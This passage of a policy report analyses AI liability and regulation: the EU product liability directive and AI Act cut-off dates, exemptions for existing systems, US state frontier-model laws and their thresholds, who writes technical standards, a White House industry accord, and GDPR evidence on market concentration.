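The directive also changes the law on updates. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defense if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A chatbot that runs on the manufacturer's own servers stays under its control for as long as people use it.

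In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused harm through AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses savings by following a chatbot's advice must therefore still rely on national law, which varies by country.

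The new directive also depends on national law, because a directive can't by itself impose liability on a private company. Each member state has until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into its own statutes. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to sue under the old statute. Judges would have to interpret that statute in line with the directive, but only as far as the statute's wording allows.

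### A chatbot released before the cut-off

The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older ones, so it would apply if a chatbot launched in Europe in June 2026 injured someone in March 2027.

| What the company did after the launch | Which directive probably applies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The 1985 directive |
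| Fixed a small security flaw in January 2027 | The 1985 directive, unless the fix counts as a product itself |
| Added long-term memory and a romantic persona in January 2027, which raised the risk to users | The new directive, if the change was a "substantial modification" |

A change is a substantial modification if product safety law treats it as one. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. When the maker makes such a change, the preamble treats the modified product as newly placed on the market. This applies to software updates and even to changes from an AI system's continuous learning.

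The wording gives companies an incentive to use the first risk assessment to list every feature they might someday add. If that assessment had predicted a romantic persona, the company could argue that adding one was not a substantial modification and that the old directive still applied.

A small update that introduces a dangerous fault is a harder case. The new directive's rule on updates would cover it, but the directive doesn't apply to the original chatbot. The injured person could argue that the update is itself software, and so a product that entered the market after the cut-off. It is also unclear what counts as one item when millions of people share the same hosted chatbot. A dryer that first goes on sale in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design dates from 2020. Someone who opens an account in 2027 might similarly claim that the chatbot was newly supplied to her.

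In practice, the exemption should fade quickly for hosted chatbots because companies replace their models every few months, whereas the exempt American coal boilers ran for decades. It could last longer for models that people download and run on their own machines, because nobody can retire those remotely.

### Congress and the state claims

American product liability is mostly state law, which Congress can override. The AI LEAD Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and states could still adopt stronger protections. Other federal proposals would limit what states can do.

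In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The preemption would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

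An ordinary product liability rule doesn't target AI, since it also applies to dryers and brake pads, so *Garcia*-style claims would have a good chance of surviving that wording. A statute like HB 5044 would be less likely to survive because it singles out chatbots. Illinois could respond that it regulates the harm chatbots do to users and not how companies develop models, but the bill imposes liability on anyone "creating" a chatbot.

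Three senators are negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" would include lawsuits.

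The proposed federal duty concerns dangers such as biological and nuclear threats, so it would do little for a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself. If the bill displaced state claims over that kind of injury, the family could have no claim, much like patients with defective devices that the FDA has fully approved.

In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

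President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An order can't repeal a state's liability law, and this one doesn't address liability for harm from AI products, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The medical device law also left open whether people could still bring product and negligence claims under state law, and the Supreme Court did not settle which patients could sue until 32 years after the law passed. A federal AI law could avoid a similar delay by answering that question in one sentence.

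## Cut-off dates, size thresholds and standards in AI law

The EU's new liability directive leaves out products that reached the market by December 9, 2026. The AI Act, which sets out what companies must do before and after they sell an AI system, also has several cut-off dates. American states have paid less attention to the age of a model than to the size of its developer. Lawmakers in both places have left much of the detail to standards and frameworks that AI companies write or help to write.

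### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. One is AI for listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing, and the other is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

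*Article 111* of the act determines what happens to AI that was already on the market. Since the EU amended it in July 2026, its main provisions work as follows:

| What was on the market | Before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | By August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | By December 2, 2026, for the duty to mark their output as artificial |
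| High-risk systems for listed uses | December 2, 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Only after a significant design change |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them. The act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to both old and new systems.

Under the exemption for general-purpose models, a company that released a model in July 2025 got two years to comply, while one that released a model a month later had to comply immediately. This exemption ends in August 2027, but few of the older models will still matter much by then. The exemption for high-risk systems in private use has no end date.

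The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They moved the cut-off from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

Because the exemption covers systems that go on sale before the rules apply, the delay also exempts more systems. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in May 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but now may never have to, as long as its design stays the same. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev.

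Under the amending regulation, a system counts as already on the market if the company lawfully sold even a single unit before the date. The company can then keep selling the same type and model without any new certification. The liability directive has no such exception for old designs.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to the amendments for nearly the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Both critics have a point, because the delay helps companies that already have a product to sell but does little to reduce later entrants' obligations.

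### A hiring tool, sold and then retrained

Suppose that in October 2027, two months before the cut-off, a vendor sells a retailer a program that ranks job applications. The program is high-risk because hiring is one of the listed uses, but it is exempt because it was sold before the cut-off. In June 2028 the vendor retrains it on the past year's applications. The program loses its exemption if the retraining counts as a significant change in design.

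The European Commission's *Recital 177*, a passage from the act's preamble, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, applies this definition to a similar hiring tool in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Its analysis suggests the following answers for the exempt program:

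| What happens after the cut-off | Is the program still exempt? |
|---|---|
| The vendor sells the unchanged program to a second employer | Yes |
| The vendor retrains it on similar data, and it performs much as before | Probably |
| The vendor retrains it on similar data, and it starts to favor men | Probably not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes markedly | Unclear, but probably not |
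| The retailer adds video analysis and uses the program to decide promotions | Very likely not, and the retailer takes on the provider's duties |

The second and third rows could describe the same retraining. Suppose the program shortlisted 40 of every 200 men and 38 of every 200 women before retraining, and 44 men and 28 women afterwards, with no change to its code. The vendor could argue that the design is the same and only the data are new. That argument is weak if a significant change means a substantial modification, because the test is then the effect on compliance. CERRE suggests that official guidance should count changes that significantly affect bias.

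The definition fits exempt systems badly, though. A program sold before the cut-off never needed a conformity assessment, so the vendor had no first assessment in which to plan for the retraining. A court might decide that any change affecting compliance ends the exemption, or it might accept whatever plans the vendor had written down at the time. The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an allowance for systems that keep learning after sale, but that allowance also depends on what the provider settled in the first assessment.

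Recital 177 mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111 mentions only design, and a recital can't override the article it explains. A retailer that started using the unchanged program to choose whom to promote could therefore argue that it was still exempt.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to CERRE's project, and they would benefit from the clear lists of permitted changes it recommends. Its examples are still useful because they show that many ordinary updates are close to the limit of what would count as a permitted change.

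Enforcement may be harder than interpretation. The act requires bias testing and performance monitoring only for the systems it covers, so the vendor of an exempt program may never collect the figures that would show the program had lost its exemption. The vendor also has a reason not to fix a flawed program, because a repair could bring all the act's duties into force. The owners of old American coal boilers had a similar reason not to modernize. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to the hiring program, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect a problem before using them.

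### Large developers first

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by the amount of computing used to train their models and by their revenue, regardless of when they entered the market. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including reporting critical safety incidents.

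New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the $500 million figure for its main duties. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

This is the reverse of grandfathering, since the heaviest duties fall on the leading incumbents. It also addresses Peltzman's point about fixed costs. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but at most 0.4 percent for one above the threshold.

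The revenue test misses some companies that could build dangerous models. A start-up might raise $3 billion from investors, spend much of it on training and have no sales. California would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer and would not require it to publish a framework. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered such a company, because its threshold was $100 million spent on computing. Spending is a better measure than revenue of what a developer can build, although revenue better reflects how much it can afford to do about safety.

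The computing test is weak in a different way, because a developer can get good results with less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a thirtieth of the California threshold, although V3 performed about as well as some leading American models of its time on many tests. It is also below 10^25, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

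California's law doesn't exempt foreign companies. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would count as a large developer if it trained a model above the computing threshold. An independent Chinese laboratory might fall below one or both thresholds. Even if it didn't, a state would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no American office. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, an American company that only runs the model isn't its developer under the California law. The thresholds may matter less to foreign developers than whether a state can enforce its law against them.

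These laws also do not cover most of the harm in the chatbot lawsuits. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Character Technologies was probably also below the revenue threshold.

Even California's law has a small exemption by date. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so models already released when the law took effect didn't need one. To keep its definitions current, the law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

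### Who writes the standards

A standard can matter more than the statute it supports. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an official "harmonised standard" has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee on AI draws its experts from national standards organizations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The group is not neutral, and a count of members doesn't show whose views prevailed. But standards work takes years of meetings, and a large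 company can spare an engineer for them more easily than a start-up or a charity can.

The work is also very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and the postponement has extended the exemption for existing systems. Some companies with people on the committee may benefit from the longer exemption, but there is no evidence that they caused the delay.

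For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and roughly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. More than 25 companies, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the code, according to merlin.obs.coe.int's *Early application of the AI Act*. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden. Meta refused to sign. The code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models that would.

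The worry is that leading firms will write rules they already meet. Such a rule requires no change from them, reassures the public and may burden a rival that works differently. California's SB 53 gives some support to this worry. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed and pointed out that it would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. The bill was still useful, because a company can't abandon a legal duty when competition gets tougher, as it could a voluntary practice. Its main duties also apply only to large developers, so they can't do much to keep small ones out. The worry is more serious for the EU's high-risk standards, which a five-person company will have to follow or replace with an alternative of its own.

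Companies reply that only they know enough to write workable rules. They have trained the largest models, seen how those models fail and tried the safeguards, which few public agencies can afford to do. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker one to let them decide. Drug makers run the trials and know more about their drugs than the FDA does, but the FDA decides how much evidence is enough. The code of practice divided the work in roughly the same way, with companies supplying information and independent experts drafting the text.

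### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, gives companies more control. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

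The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies then agreed to. By December 31, each must have a team monitoring model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

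An "internal" standard is one the company adopts for itself, so it could satisfy this commitment by writing down what it already does. This resembles the self-certification of food ingredients, except that an outside auditor will look at the result. The usefulness of the audit depends on what the auditor checks. If a company's standard requires a test for help with biological weapons but sets no passing score, an auditor can confirm that the company ran the test without learning whether the model is safe.

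Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a large loophole in the accord's audit provision and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in the answer, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Her question is still fair, because each company picks and pays its auditor, much as food companies pick the panels that review their ingredients.

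For now the accord can't do much harm to competitors, because it binds only its six signatories. That could change if it gains legal force, which the White House was considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If officials required every developer to meet the signatories' own standards, six incumbents would have set the conditions for everyone else to enter the market. A size threshold like California's would avoid most of that problem. The accord may also already benefit its signatories, if it persuades Congress that a binding law is unnecessary.

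### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

Nobody can yet measure whether AI rules favor large firms, because most of the rules are too new. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost every size.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. That estimate does not count the value of better privacy.

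The fall in new apps is more worrying than the loss of existing ones, which may have had few users. But the law applied to the whole store at once, so there was no comparable group of unaffected apps, and other changes in 2018 could explain part of the drop. The study also shows that large firms faced fewer newcomers, but it doesn't show directly that they gained.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, looked at large firms more directly by recording which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17 percent on an index that gives extra weight to large market shares. Google and Facebook gained most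 in relative terms.

Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. This is good evidence that a new law can push customers toward large suppliers, but weaker evidence that customers stay with them. Website owners may have become less cautious once they saw how little the law was enforced, in which case a strictly enforced law would have a longer effect.

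The vendor study probably applies best to the AI Act's high-risk rules. An employer that buys a hiring program has its own duties under the act, much as a website does under the GDPR, and may choose a well-known supplier to be safe. Neither study is very relevant to the California, New York and Illinois laws, whose main duties don't apply to small developers. Frontier models also differ from phone apps because the cost of training already keeps most companies out of the market.

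The GDPR required existing apps to comply or leave the market, but the AI Act lets existing high-risk systems stay as they are. The AI Act should therefore cause fewer exits, but it could reduce new entry more than the GDPR did, because newcomers will have to pay for compliance while competing with exempt products.

How much a product is disadvantaged by entering the market after the cut-off depends on the cost of compliance. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That would be 5 to 8 percent of a year's sales for a company with one product and €500,000 in revenue, and less than a tenth of 1 percent for a company with €50 million. A start-up could survive this expense, especially if it came only once. But the vendor of an identical program that reached its first customer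 a day before the cut-off would pay nothing until it changed the program significantly.
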